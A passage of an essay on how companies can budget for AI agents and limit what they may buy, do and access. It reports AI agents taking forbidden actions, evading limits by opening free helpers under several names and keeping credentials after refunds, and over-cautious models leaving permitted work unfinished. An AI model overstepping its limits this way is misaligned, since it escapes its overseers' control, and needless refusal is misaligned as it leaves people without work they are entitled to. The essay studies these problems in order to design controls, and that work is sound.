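In a dispute, the signatures are good evidence that someone approved these limits and that this agent made the purchase within them. They don't show that the company got what it wanted. Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Mandate*, point out that AP2 protects a transaction once someone has signed it, but not the catalogue pages and messages that shaped the agent's choice. If a dishonest supplier lists a weak bearing as equivalent to the right one, the agent may buy it even though every signature is valid. Aviv and colleagues catalogued 48 threats and rated eight as high risk in at least one setup. They demonstrated those eight on their own testbed because they found no complete public deployment, so nobody yet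 knows how common such fraud will be.

A mandate also doesn't show that the manager herself had authority to spend the money. *Provable Authority* (2026) describes a ChainIT protocol that records who delegated what to an agent, and under which version of company policy. The protocol also reserves money before each payment, much as Khan's software does before each model call. When the agent proposes paying a new vendor $50,000, a person with enough authority can approve that payment without changing the agent's limits for later ones.

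These formats may converge. Help Net Security's *FIDO Alliance wants to keep AI agents from going rogue* (2026) reports that Google has handed AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, an industry standards body, and that Mastercard has contributed a related framework. Members from Mastercard and Visa chair the group working on both.

### When the limit changes during a negotiation

A permission can change between the time an agent checks it and the time the agent uses it. If a company cuts its procurement agent's spending limit from $20,000 to $10,000 during a negotiation, and the agent checks the limit only at the start, it could agree to a price above the new limit.

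Suppose an agent reads its $20,000 spending limit at 9 a.m. and starts negotiating to buy a set of pumps. At 11 a.m. the finance department halves the limit. At 2 p.m. the supplier offers a price of $15,000, and the agent accepts. The log shows that the purchase passed a check against the old limit, but it is $5,000 over the new one, and the supplier may well hold the company to the deal. If the deal were between two of the company's own agents, finance could simply cancel it. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for Australia's industry department, warn that governance that is adequate within one organisation doesn't carry over when its agents deal with those of other organisations.

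A second check just before the agent commits would have stopped the pump order at 2 p.m. This leaves a small gap, because the limit could change between that check and the acceptance. The company can close the gap by having the software that stores the limit also send the acceptance. A cooling-off period would let the company withdraw from any bad order that still gets through, but suppliers may charge more for an order that the buyer can cancel.

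Signed mandates have the same weakness. A supplier checks an order against the limits in the mandate, so an order under a mandate signed at $20,000 can still pass after finance has cut the limit. AP2 recommends setting the shortest expiry that lets the agent finish its task, which reduces the problem but makes long negotiations awkward.

Sohail and Haider had a version of this problem in their own product. At first, it calculated a user's permitted actions once per session and did not account for later changes of role or workspace. It now recalculates the permitted actions whenever the context changes.

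*DEPUTYBENCH* (Zhao and Lin, 2026) gives a strong reason to have software outside the agent check the current limit, instead of relying on the agent to look for changes. It tested 12 models on office tasks that depend on such details. In one, a supervisor asks the agent to approve a payment of 86,400. The usual limit is 100,000, but a notice lowers it to 50,000, and the right answer depends on whether the notice has taken effect. Zhao and Lin had removed the software check that would normally block a forbidden action. Across all the tasks, in runs where an action was forbidden, the models refrained from it 88.0% of the time and took it the other 12%.

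In a follow-up with six models and 27 tasks, the agents went ahead in 10.3% of runs when the evidence about permission was missing, compared with 3.5% when the records showed they had no permission. Most of the gap came from four privacy tasks. In one of these, which required a running total of data sent abroad, the agents went ahead in 26 of 36 runs without the full count.

### Authority that arrives with a purchase

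An agent that can buy things may also acquire powers that its company did not grant. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents*, imagine an agent with $20 to rent one isolated computer that can only read data. The agent places a proper order, pays the right price and gets a valid receipt, but the computer comes with an administrator's credential and access to outside networks.

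The transaction passes every check because the problem is in what the provider delivered. Zhu and Wang prove that a monitor with access only to the transaction records can't reliably tell a safe purchase from a dangerous one, because two purchases with identical records can give an agent different powers.

Their solution puts three steps between delivery and use:

- **Quarantine.** The provider's delivery goes into a vault that the agent can't open.
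- **Inspection.** Separate software asks the provider what the resource can actually do, whatever the order said. If a detail is unclear, the software assumes the widest power consistent with the evidence, or rejects the resource.
- **Activation.** The software compares those powers with the limits for the task, counting everything the agent already holds. If they fit, the agent gets a reference through which it can request actions, while the credential itself stays in the vault. The software checks again each time the agent uses the resource.

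In the example, the administrator's credential never leaves quarantine. The company may lose $20, but the agent doesn't become an administrator. Because activation depends on all of the agent's resources together, a company can also let the agent read confidential data or publish to the web, but not both.

A spending limit can't replace narrow permissions, because some resources cost nothing. Zhu and Wang describe an agent that is allowed one active helper but signs up for four free ones under four names, exceeding its limit without spending any money.

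Refunds cause a similar problem. The agent rents a computer for $20, receives a credential and gets its money back, but the credential still works. If it does this five times, it has five working credentials and the full $20 in its budget. Under Zhu and Wang's scheme, a refund restores the money but doesn't free up a place for another resource while the old one is still live.

They prove that the scheme keeps an agent's powers within its limits, given eleven assumptions. Some are standard for secure databases. Others ask a lot of the outside world:

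- Every purchase, delivery and later use goes through the controlling software.
- The provider's information about the resource is genuine.
- The inspection accounts for every power that matters.
- The software can tell when several accounts belong to the same owner.
- Current policies and cancellations are readable at the moment of use.

An agent with an ordinary web browser could break the first assumption by opening an account that the software has no record of. The third assumption will also be hard to meet. Zhu and Wang audited 32 items from five outside sources, and none contained everything activation requires.

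In Zhu and Wang's tests, the reference version accepted all 20 legitimate sequences of events and rejected all 40 unsafe ones. They set these cases themselves, so the result mainly shows that the design does what they intended. No one knows how often real purchases bring unwanted powers, but cloud companies already guard against some cases. AWS, for instance, requires separate permissions to start a machine and to give it a particular set of rights.

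### What governments advise

Singapore has the more complete official guidance. Its government launched the framework at Davos in January 2026, as MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) announced, and IMDA revised it in May after feedback from more than 60 companies. IMDA recommends that:

- each agent have a unique identity, tied to a person, a department or a supervising agent, in a central register;
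- its permissions cover only what it needs, end with the session or after a set time, and not pass to other agents;
- nobody give an agent more authority than they have themselves;
- there be a clear route for requesting more.

IMDA also prefers software-enforced limits over instructions in a prompt. It admits that current permission systems suit agents poorly. Most grant fixed permissions, while an agent's needs change during a task, and they don't easily handle an agent that serves several people or starts other agents. Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* notes that compliance is voluntary, though organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do.

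The United States is at an earlier stage. Booth, Fisher and colleagues at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) propose a project to apply existing identity standards to agents (*Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, 2026). One such standard is OAuth, the system behind many "log in with" buttons. One of their questions for reviewers is how to set least privilege for an agent when nobody can fully predict which actions it will need. NIST received more than 600 responses, according to the description of a November conference talk (Galluzzo, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, 2026). The demonstration project was still in planning at the time of the talk.

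### Blocking useful work

NIST's question is also the main objection to narrow permissions. If a factory's three usual suppliers are out of stock, a human buyer can phone a fourth, but an agent permitted to contact only those three has to stop, and the production line waits for a part that was available across town. The more unusual the situation, the more likely the agent is to lack a permission it needs, and unusual situations are where its judgement could be most useful.

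Zhao and Lin's results give a sense of how much legitimate work caution can prevent. The two safest models, GPT 6 Astra and GPT 6.1 Sol, avoided the forbidden action in 99.1% of runs but left 15.8% and 11.6% of legitimate tasks unfinished. Gemini 4 was almost as safe, at 98.2%, and left only 5.8% unfinished. Zhao and Lin had switched off enforcement, so these figures reflect the models' own behaviour and are only a rough guide to what a permission system would block.

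Badly written restrictions can block good work. In Sohail and Haider's test, a rule for updating customer records lacked two default values, and the agent failed five times in a row before they fixed the rule. A company with hundreds of such rules has to maintain them all, and Podala Narasimha warns that the rules in different tools will become inconsistent.

The best reply is that a blocked agent needn't stop working. In Podala Narasimha's scheme, every tool that changes something has a counterpart that only proposes the change. The spare-parts agent could find the fourth supplier, draft the order and send it to the manager, who would lose a few minutes instead of a day. This depends on someone reading the request and answering promptly, and people get tired of approving things.

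The reply works best for jobs like restocking, where the company can list most of the necessary actions beforehand. It is weaker for open-ended work such as diagnosing an obscure software fault, where an agent may need many permissions that nobody foresaw. In those cases, a company can give the agent broad permissions on an isolated copy of the system, with no live data or internet access, and let it return a proposed fix.

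## The case for adaptive planning without fixed budgets

Uber spent its 2026 budget for AI coding tools in four months. Some managers and accountants would blame the annual budget, because it tied the company to an outdated guess for a whole year, though a defender of fixed limits might say Uber needed a firmer cap. The budget's critics would forecast again whenever something important changes and release money as the work appears.

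Their model, Beyond Budgeting, is much older than AI agents. Jeremy Hope and Robin Fraser founded the Beyond Budgeting Roundtable in 1998 with 20 corporate sponsors, according to an interview with Steve Morlidge, whose employer, Unilever, was one of them (*There are many ways to do Beyond Budgeting*, 2023). In *Who needs budgets?* (2003), Hope and Fraser argued that companies should abolish budgeting as most of them practise it. They said the budget and the command-and-control culture around it kept companies from adjusting quickly to their markets, however much they had spent on computer networks and new management tools.

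### One number for three jobs

Statoil, the Norwegian oil company now called Equinor, decided in 2005 to give up budgets. Bjarte Bogsnes, who worked on the change, says in Management Innovation eXchange's *Meet the Winners* that most companies budget to set targets, forecast and allocate resources. A target is what the company wants to happen, a forecast is what it expects to happen, and an allocation is the resources it makes available. When one number has to serve as all three, people have reasons to distort it.

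Suppose a manager expects her team of customer-service AI agents to spend $50,000 next year. The figure she submits will also determine how much the team may spend, so she asks for $65,000 to be safe. The finance department knows that managers pad their requests and cuts everyone's by 10%, which leaves her with a target of $58,500. If she then spends $57,000, she looks thrifty, although she has spent $7,000 more than she thought she needed. The company never records her actual forecast of $50,000. *Good without a budget* (Norwegian School of Economics, 2008) describes the same kind of gaming in ordinary companies, where units exaggerate costs or move income between periods to meet fixed goals.

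Ambitious targets also make bad forecasts. If the company wants its agents to resolve 90% of requests without human help but expects them to manage 75%, it should hire enough people to handle the other 25%. If it plans from the target, it will hire enough for only 10%, and the staff will face two and a half times the work they can do.

### How Statoil separated them

Statoil kept targets, forecasts and allocations but gave each its own numbers, schedule and time horizon. Beyond Budgeting Roundtable's *Our Principles* lists twelve principles, and the four most relevant here cover targets, forecasts, resource allocation and autonomy.

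The Roundtable says that targets should be ambitious and relative, and that managers should avoid fixed numbers handed down from above. Instead of a budget, Statoil's board approved goals such as ranking in the top quarter of a group of oil and gas companies on return on capital and on production cost per unit. A relative target adjusts automatically when the oil price falls, because competitors face the same fall, though comparisons have their own problems.

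Forecasts should be simple and unbiased. Many companies use a rolling forecast, which they revise on a fixed schedule, often every quarter, to look the same distance ahead each time, often five quarters. From 2011, Statoil instead wanted each unit to update its forecast when something important happened and to choose how far ahead to look. Its oil traders could see little beyond three weeks, while three years was a short time for people bringing a new discovery into production. Nobody was supposed to "deliver" on a forecast, since its purpose was to warn managers while they could still change course. Bogsnes admits that some employees kept treating their cost forecast as a request for money.

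The principle on resources is to make them available when people need them. Bogsnes compares an annual budget to a bank that lends only in October. Statoil took funding decisions all year round and as late as it could, when it knew more about both the project and its own finances, and it could still refuse. For running costs, it offered its businesses a choice of controls, which would also fit teams of AI agents:

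| Control | At Statoil | For agents that answer customers |
|---|---|---|
| Burn rate | Stay near an agreed level of activity | About $5,000 of compute a week |
| Unit cost | Spend more if you produce more | At most $1 per resolved request |
| Benchmark | Keep unit cost below the average of peers | Cost per request below the average of similar teams |
| Profit | Spend what maximises profit | Use more compute while it earns more than it costs |
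| No target | Managers watch the trend and step in if necessary | An alert when weekly spending jumps |

The autonomy principle is to trust people with freedom and not to punish everyone when someone abuses it. Teams at Statoil could change their own targets and forecasts at any time. They needed approval from one level up for a big change, but only had to report a small one. Nearly all of the company's 1,200 or so team plans were open to every employee, so colleagues could see if a team only ever lowered its targets. Even without a budget, Statoil still controlled who could commit its money. Staff had to ask whether a cost fell within their authority, for example, and needed approval for intercontinental flights.

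Traditional budgeting was never quite as rigid as its critics suggest. James O. McKinsey's *Budgetary Control* (1922), the first book on the subject, already advised companies to revise their plans and to shorten the budget period when markets were uncertain. But McKinsey still compared results with estimates, so relative targets are a bigger departure from traditional budgeting than revising the numbers is.

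### The record in companies

The Swedish bank Handelsbanken gave up budgets in the 1970s under its chief executive, Jan Wallander, and compared its branches with one another and with competitors on profitability. This shows that a large bank can work without a budget, but Wallander also moved decisions from head office to the branches, so we can't tell how much of the bank's success came from giving up budgets.

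Statoil's record is similarly hard to interpret. Bogsnes reports that the company beat its peer group's average for several years, except around a merger in 2007, but says it was too early to measure lasting results. When a reader suggested that working without budgets might have contributed to Statoil's recent oil discoveries, Bogsnes answered that nobody could prove it. He also had an interest in the model's success because he had written a book promoting it. The system did last. A January 2018 update on Flowdays describes Statoil merging its risk management into the system.

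*Management Control without Budgets* (Østergren and Stensaker, 2011) is an outside study of how the head office of a large oil and energy company adopted Beyond Budgeting and how two business units put it into practice. The new controls changed the relationship between head office and the divisions, and made the divisions depend on one another in new ways. A company that lets several teams of agents draw on common funds should expect the same, because a surge in one team's spending leaves less for the others. The study describes how the controls worked but doesn't measure whether they improved results. Østergren also led a research programme on Beyond Budgeting that Statoil financed, according to NHH.

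Adoption can be uneven within one company. *Budgeting changes and success* (Kihn, 2023) reviews earlier research, including a study of three business units in a multinational. One unit worked as head office prescribed, but people in the other two struggled to see the benefits, and one of those units went back to traditional budgets. At a multinational bank, the attempt to drop budgets stalled soon after it began.

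Most companies have kept their budgets and improved them. When Libby and Lindsay surveyed medium-sized and large North American organisations for a 2010 study, most still used budgets for control and considered them worthwhile. Kihn reports that 46% of respondents to that survey planned to change their budgeting within two years, for instance by using rolling forecasts or by starting with less detailed budgets and updating them. Kihn also surveyed 28 business units of Finnish manufacturers in 2004 and again in 2016–17. Almost all had kept budgets, and fixed budgets remained widespread even though rolling ones had become more common.

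Kihn's results also suggest that frequent revision is not a reliable remedy. In 2004, using fixed budgets was associated with lower satisfaction with the budgeting process, but in the later survey, using revised budgets was. The sample was small, and 20 of the 28 respondents were finance chiefs, who may like budgets more than their colleagues do.

*An empirical investigation of beyond budgeting practices* (Matějka, Merchant and O'Grady, 2021) compared 80 organisations that had adopted Beyond Budgeting with 121 that had not. The adopters were more decentralised and allocated resources more flexibly, but many had trouble relying less on a fixed annual budget. *Beyond Budgeting and Change* (Sandalgaard and Bukh, 2020), a study of a global food cooperative, predicted that many companies inspired by the model will keep fixed budget targets.

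The most favorable figures come from consultancies. *Beyond Budgeting at 25* (Bogsnes, 2023) cites a Boston Consulting Group survey in which almost 60% of companies using the model reported higher sales and more than half reported a cheaper planning process. These companies were judging their own decision, there was no comparison group, and consultancies can sell the model to their clients. Sebastian Becker, who studied several companies that had dropped their budgets, told the Global Network for Advanced Management (2015) that research had not yet found a way to measure how budgeting or its absence affects business success. Later research has not settled the question, so although companies can clearly run without annual budgets, nobody has shown that they perform better as a result.

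### Applying the model to AI agents

Nobody appears to have tested Beyond Budgeting on AI agents. Still, a company could apply most of the model to them with tools it already has:

1. It sets a target for results, such as the compute cost per resolved request, and doesn't use that target to decide how much the team may spend.
2. It forecasts spending from the logs of recent work, looking only as far ahead as the work allows. No manager's allocation or bonus depends on the forecast, so nobody gains by padding it.
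3. It releases compute and money in small amounts, perhaps weekly, and puts a hard limit on each release.
4. It lists the events that require a new forecast, such as a change of more than 10% in token prices, a new model or a jump in workload.
5. It lets each team decide how to use what it has. Someone more senior approves large shifts between teams, while the teams only report small ones.
6. It handles permissions separately, so that a team with more money doesn't automatically get access to more systems.

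The hard limit in step 3 is compatible with Beyond Budgeting because the company can change the next release whenever the forecast changes. It also protects the company better than a single limit for the whole quarter. If a team gets $60,000 for 12 weeks all at the start, an agent stuck in a loop in the first week could spend all of it. With weekly releases of $5,000, the agent could spend at most $5,000 before someone has to decide whether to release more.

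### Twelve weeks with two teams

Suppose a company has one team of agents answering customers and another updating old software. Each team has a budget of $60,000 for 12 weeks and starts by spending $5,000 a week. At the start of week 5, token prices halve and customer requests double. The support team now does twice the work at half the price, so it still spends $5,000 a week. The software team's weekly spending falls to $2,500.

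| | Support team | Software team |
|---|---|---|
| Spent in weeks 1–4 | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| New forecast for weeks 5–12 | $40,000 | $20,000 |
| New forecast for all 12 weeks | $60,000 | $40,000 |
| Fixed budget | $60,000 | $60,000 |
| Not needed | $0 | $20,000 |

Under a fixed budget, the software team keeps the $20,000, and its manager has a strong incentive to spend it before week 12. If the company makes a new forecast in week 5, it can spend the money elsewhere. At the new prices, $20,000 pays for a third team to do as much work as the software team over the remaining eight weeks.

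The fall in price happens to cover the support team's extra work exactly. If the company had set its limits in tokens, at the original price of $1 per million, each team would have had 60 billion tokens and used 5 billion a week. From week 5, the support team would have needed 10 billion a week, so its remaining 40 billion would have run out at the end of week 8. Customers would then have got no answers, even though the company had spent only $70,000 of its $120,000.

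Targets need the same attention. If the support team resolved 5,000 requests a week for $5,000, its target might have been $1 per request. After week 5 a request costs 50 cents, so the team could waste half its tokens and still meet the target. Statoil's rules allowed teams to change a target that events had made too easy, and in this case the company should require the change.

A new forecast can also be wrong, but releasing money late limits the damage. Suppose the company sets up the third team, and in week 9 prices return to their old level. The support team now needs $10,000 a week and the software team $5,000, or $60,000 in total for the last four weeks. If the company has paid the third team $2,500 at a time, it has $40,000 left. It can stop the third team and give the other two $20,000 each. That covers all of the software team's work and half of the support team's, the same as under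 the fixed budgets, and the company has also had four weeks of work from the third team. If it had paid the third team the full $20,000 in week 5, it would have only $30,000 left for the original two.

If neither prices nor workloads had changed, a new forecast would have produced the same $60,000 for each team, and the afternoon spent on it would have been wasted. Bogsnes accepts the general point. In its planning workbook, the Roundtable asks companies to judge how stable and predictable their surroundings are, and accepts that traditional budgeting may suit those in a stable business. Adaptive planning adds little for an agent that resets about the same number of passwords every week. The case for it is stronger for coding agents, whose prices and workloads both changed greatly during 2026.

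### Adjusting budgets during a project

Computer scientists have reached similar ideas without starting from Beyond Budgeting. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen (2026), in *Teaming Up with AI*, observe that companies usually can't adapt an agent's budget as a project progresses, which they find wasteful. They contrast this with online advertising, where an advertiser sets a budget and the platform manages it over time, taking account of risk and the return the advertiser wants. Such a platform can spend less on days when clicks are expensive and more when they are cheap. A similar controller for agents could spend less on a module that is going well and save the money for one whose tests keep failing.

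Their experiment covers the smaller problem of dividing a set budget among a project's tasks. In one version, an AI agent divided the money directly. In the other, the agent only estimated the quality that each amount of money would buy for each task, and an ordinary algorithm then calculated the best division.

Suppose the agent has $20 to spend on testing and documentation. It estimates that the first $10 spent on testing would add 20 points of quality and the next $10 would add 5, while the first $10 spent on documentation would add 10. The algorithm therefore gives each task $10, for an estimated gain of 30 points, compared with 25 if all $20 went to testing.

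The algorithm preserved more of the quality that the agents reached with an unlimited budget. Its lead grew as the budget shrank from 80% to 30% of what the unlimited run had used, and as the projects became harder. In earlier trials, agents could predict what different tasks needed but were worse at working out the best division of the budget from those predictions. This gives some support to keeping forecasts and allocations separate, though for a different reason from Statoil's. Statoil wanted to stop managers from skewing their forecasts, whereas the agents' forecasts were usable but they were weaker at calculating allocations. The experiment had no changing targets or budget revisions along the way, so it isn't a test of Beyond Budgeting.

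### The autonomy budget

Bhati (2026), in *Beyond Code Generation*, would budget for more than money. Each task that a company hands to a coding agent uses up compute, exposes the company to some risk of failure and takes up people's attention, and Bhati calls the combined allowance an autonomy budget. The company considers several plans for a task, which may differ in the model, the number of attempts or the amount of review, and picks the plan p with the highest score:

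score(p) = E[V(p)] − λC(p) − μE[L(p)] − νH(p)

E is the expected value, the average over possible outcomes weighted by their probability. V is the value of work that passes all the required tests and reviews, C is the cost in money and compute, L is the loss if something goes wrong, and H is the human attention the plan requires. The company sets the weights λ, μ and ν as a matter of policy, according to how much it wants to avoid C, L and H. A plan that breaks a mandatory security or reliability rule is ineligible, whatever its score.

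Take a coding task that is worth $500 if it succeeds. An agent could do the task, and an engineer could review its work either briefly or thoroughly. Let λ and μ be 1, and let ν be the value of an hour of the engineer's time.

| | Quick look | Thorough review |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value | $500 | $500 |
| Compute | $40 | $90 |
| Expected loss from failure | $300 | $50 |
| Engineer's time | 0.5 hours | 2 hours |
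| Score if an hour is worth $80 | $120 | $200 |
| Score if an hour is worth $200 | $60 | −$40 |

At $80 an hour, the thorough review scores higher. In a busy week, when the same hour is worth $200, the quick look scores higher, although the agent is no safer than before. The formula can therefore lead to less review just when more work is arriving, which is why the mandatory rules matter. If the task involves payments and the company requires a thorough review for those, the quick look is not an option, and the negative score means the task should wait until an engineer has time.

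Budgets for agents should include the human attention needed to review their work. Bhati cites a study of more than 100,000 software developers in which autonomous agents raised the number of saved code changes by 180% but the number of releases by only 30%. Bhati attributes the gap to review, testing and the other stages between writing code and shipping it. A company that gives its agents more compute without adding reviewers may only lengthen the queue of changes waiting for review.

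Bhati presents the autonomy budget as a proposal that still needs testing. The costs and losses in the formula are forecasts, and if the team that wants to run the agent supplies them, it has a reason to understate them, a weakness Hope and Fraser would recognise. The company would do better to take them from the logs of similar tasks. The formula also scores one task at a time, so ten tasks can each have a positive score but together need more reviewers than the company has. The company then has to raise ν until the demand for reviewers fits the supply.

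### What agents may lack

The main objection to applying Beyond Budgeting to AI agents is that it was designed for people. Its advocates expect employees to care about the company's purpose, treat its money as their own and answer for what they do. Liu (2026), in *The Organizational Behavior of Agentic AI*, argues that groups of AI agents can resemble human organisations without having the motivation, trust or moral accountability that hold those organisations together. The agents' behaviour depends on prompts, memory, tools and permissions. In simulations of 8,000 tasks and in runs with real models, Liu found that groups of agents arranged like human teams often did worse when the arrangement lost information in handovers or created more work to check. Liu did not test Beyond Budgeting, but the result suggests that a way of managing people may not work for agents.

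Bogsnes's department at Statoil had no travel budget, yet a colleague spent days considering whether to send two people to Houston. He looked at the team's cost trend and agreed because the Houston office had pleaded for help, but he might have refused the next time. The department could do without a limit because he cared what the trip cost. An AI agent without a cost target may aim only to finish its task, and telling it to be thrifty is a weak substitute for a limit.

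Defenders of the model can reply that separating the target, forecast and allocation requires neither trust nor motivation, since a company can record them in three spreadsheet columns whatever the agents are like. The people who run the agents do have motives, and they are the ones who would pad a budget request. The separation also helps if an agent estimates its own needs, because a high estimate no longer gets it a bigger allowance.

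This reply works for targets, forecasts and allocations, but not for the principle of autonomy. Statoil dealt firmly with people who abused its trust, but only after the fact, and relied on everyone else to behave well without new rules. An agent has no job to lose, and if a company runs a hundred copies of the same model, they may all make the same mistake at once. The company can still plan adaptively, but it should keep hard limits on each agent and use the forecasts to decide how high to set them.

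## The case for letting agents bid for resources

A company that releases money to its agent teams every week still needs someone to decide how much each team gets. The finance department can see what each team spent last week, but it can't easily tell that one team has a customer waiting while another could run the same job on Sunday. Supporters of bidding would give every team or agent a budget, in dollars or internal credits, and let them compete for compute and work. Prices rise for whatever is scarce, and each bidder decides whether its task is worth the price.

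The argument goes back to a 1945 essay by the economist Friedrich Hayek. He wrote that no planner can collect all the knowledge an economy depends on, because people on the spot hold much of it and it keeps changing. Prices let them act on what they know without first explaining it to anyone.

### Google's market for chips

Google allocates several hundred thousand of its AI training chips through an internal market. Sivan, Paes Leme and colleagues, who helped build it, describe it in *Quota Marketplace* (2026). Before the market, administrators divided the chips every quarter or half-year and changed little in between. They knew the company's goals but not how urgent each request was or whether a job could run in another data centre. Engineers knew both of these things about their own jobs but couldn't compare them with other units' jobs.

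Administrators now give each team an income of credits, and software bids on the team's behalf. About once a minute, the market sets a price p for each type of chip. A team that bids b credits and wants d chips receives the smaller of d and b/p. The price p is set so that these amounts add up to the supply.

Suppose three teams share 100 chips. At first team C wants 10, and the price settles at 1 credit. When C's demand rises to 30, the price rises to 1.2 credits.

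| Team | Credits bid | Chips wanted | Chips received at 1 credit | Chips wanted later | Chips received at 1.2 credits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 100 | 60 | 100 | 50 |
| B | 30 | 100 | 30 | 100 | 25 |
| C | 30 | 10 | 10 | 30 | 25 |

C gets most of the extra chips it wants, and nobody has to hold a meeting about which team should lose them.

Sivan and colleagues report that 93% of one popular type of chip was in use under the market, compared with 75% in a pool of similar size that Google still divided the old way. In the old pool, 33.5% of the chips were running jobs that used spare capacity without any priority from the company, compared with under 6% in the market pool. This wasn't a controlled experiment, and the teams and jobs in the two pools may differ, but the gap is large and was measured at real scale. The bidders are simple programs that follow settings chosen by human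 teams, so the market's success doesn't show that AI agents can judge what to bid.

### From the contract net to agent economies

Computer scientists have let programs bid for work since at least 1980, when Reid Smith described the contract net. A computer with a task announces it, receives bids from other computers, and awards the contract. In the 1990s Michael Wellman developed market-oriented programming, in which software calculates the prices that balance supply and demand among artificial agents and allocates resources at those prices. Both methods suited programs whose costs someone could write down in advance.

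Interest in bidding revived with AI agents. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) argue that a single coordinator often cannot weigh the wishes of a great many users, and that markets are a natural alternative. One of their proposals would give every user the same amount of a virtual currency, which the users' agents would use to bid for computing power, datasets and places at the front of the queue. The proposal borrows the philosopher Ronald Dworkin's test of fairness, which is that no user should prefer what another user has after the auction.

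Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that under their proposal, agents with equal budgets still wouldn't compete equally, because a more capable agent may bid more cleverly or get more out of the same hour of computing. They also worry that agents trading with the outside economy could cause damage faster than people can react. Automated trading programs contributed to a similar problem in the "flash crash" of 2010, when share prices collapsed too quickly for people to respond.

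### Why bidding can beat fixed assignment

*MarketBench* (Fradkin and Krishnan, 2026) gives the clearest account of what bidding could add. In its example, a principal has a task and two agents, one cheap and one better but more expensive. Without bids, the principal can always use the cheap agent, always use the better one, or run both and keep whichever answer works. With bids, each agent looks at the task first. If the agents know whether they can do it, only those that can will bid, and the principal hires the cheapest bidder.

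Suppose a task is worth $10. The cheap agent costs $1 and can do half of all tasks, while the better one costs $4 and can do 80%. Whether one agent can do a task is independent of whether the other can.

| Rule | Chance of success | Expected cost | Expected value minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the cheap agent | 50% | $1.00 | $4.00 |
| Always the better agent | 80% | $4.00 | $4.00 |
| Both at once | 90% | $5.00 | $4.00 |
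| Bidding | 90% | $2.10 | $6.90 |

Bidding succeeds as often as running both agents, at less than half the cost. It never funds a redundant or hopeless attempt. Fradkin and Krishnan prove that, under these assumptions, bidding does at least as well as each of the three fixed rules for any parameter values.

Their comparison leaves out a fourth rule that many companies would try first: start with the cheap agent, test its work, and use the better one if it fails. This rule also succeeds 90% of the time, and it costs $3.00 on average, for a gain of $6.00. It doesn't require the agents to know their own abilities, but it does require a quick and reliable test. Software usually has one, but the company with the spare-parts agent may not learn for months whether a bearing was any good. Bidding is therefore most valuable where failure is expensive or slow to detect.

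Bidding can help even if an agent's estimate of its own abilities is imperfect, as long as the agent has some information about its chances of success that the principal lacks.

### What agents know about themselves

Fradkin and Krishnan tested this on 93 programming tasks from SWE-bench Lite, a collection of real bugs in open-source Python projects. Six models, all from the second half of 2025, read each bug report and estimated their chance of fixing the bug in one attempt and how many tokens they would need. The researchers then compared the estimates with actual runs.

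| Model | Stated success | Actual success | Estimated tokens | Actual tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 76.5% | 80.6% | 14,774 | 35,820 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.8% | 77.4% | 18,333 | 53,085 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 92.9% | 80.6% | 1,801 | 55,969 |
| GPT-5.2 | 63.2% | 80.6% | 2,909 | 25,036 |
| GPT-5.2-pro | 66.3% | 79.6% | 2,647 | 3,970 |
| GPT-5-mini | 61.4% | 75.3% | 2,595 | 28,276 |

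The models were about equally good at fixing bugs, with success rates between 75% and 81%, but the chances of success they stated ranged from 61% to 93%. Most were poorly calibrated, meaning their stated probabilities didn't closely match how often they succeeded. Bidding also requires an agent to tell the tasks it can do from the ones it can't, so an accurate average isn't enough. Only the two Claude models made better forecasts than they would have by giving their average success rate for every task.

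The models' token estimates were far too low. The main text gives a median ratio of estimated to actual tokens of 0.02, while the appendix gives 0.19. The higher figure fits the table better, since the models' typical estimates range from 3% to 67% of the tokens they used. Part of the error may arise because the models had to estimate a single attempt from the bug report and the test commands, whereas in the actual runs they could execute tests, read the results and revise their work.

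Showing each model its own success rate, confidence and token use on the other tasks beforehand helped somewhat. The average stated chance of success rose from 72.7% to 80.6%, close to the actual rate of 79.0%, but the median token ratio rose only from 0.19 to 0.25.

### How overconfidence wins work

Fradkin and Krishnan turned each pair of estimates into the lowest payment at which the agent would expect to break even. The agent receives the payment only if it succeeds, and it pays a penalty if it fails:

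bid = (token cost + penalty × (1 − p)) / p

where p is the stated chance of success. With a token cost of $0.10 and a penalty of $2, an agent that states 80% bids (0.10 + 0.40) / 0.80, or about $0.63. One that states 93% bids (0.10 + 0.14) / 0.93, or about $0.26. If both really succeed 80% of the time, the overconfident agent undercuts the accurate one by more than half and wins the job. At a payment of $0.50, it expects to make about 22 cents and in fact loses 10 cents on average.

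Underconfident agents can also lose jobs by bidding too high. In the simulated auctions, each model bid alone against a hidden price limit, drawn at random between $0 and $1, and got the job at the limit price if its bid was below the limit. With a token cost of $0.10, a model that stated less than 70% confidence could never win. At 63%, for example, it had to ask for about $1.33, which was above the highest possible limit.

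| Model | Auctions won | Profit per task | Profit with full information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 28.2% | $0.080 | $0.260 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29.3% | $0.064 | $0.288 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 84.6% | $0.303 | $0.391 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.4% | $0.006 | $0.385 |
| GPT-5.2-pro | 5.3% | $0.007 | $0.227 |
| GPT-5-mini | 21.6% | $0.050 | $0.375 |

The last column shows what each model would have earned if it had known exactly which tasks it could solve and had declined the rest. GPT-5.2 earned less than 2% of that, because it turned down nearly everything, including most of the tasks it would have done well. Reminding the models of their records didn't help here, and average profit fell from 8.5 to 8.2 cents.

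Gemini's profit looks too high, though. It failed 19.4% of the tasks. If it failed the jobs it won at the same rate, it would have paid about $0.33 a task in penalties and received about $0.39, leaving roughly $0.06. The published profits probably don't deduct the full penalty, so the table is better evidence that overconfidence wins work than that it is profitable.

### A market against a manager

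In a further test on 50 of the tasks, Fradkin and Krishnan had the six models bid for work and then do it. Each task allowed two attempts, each by a different model. The market solved 29 tasks, while GPT-5.2 working alone solved 24. To find out whether the bidding or the mix of models explained the market's lead, they had GPT-5.2-pro assign the work to the same six models. This router solved 27 tasks, and the market solved 23 when they ran it again.

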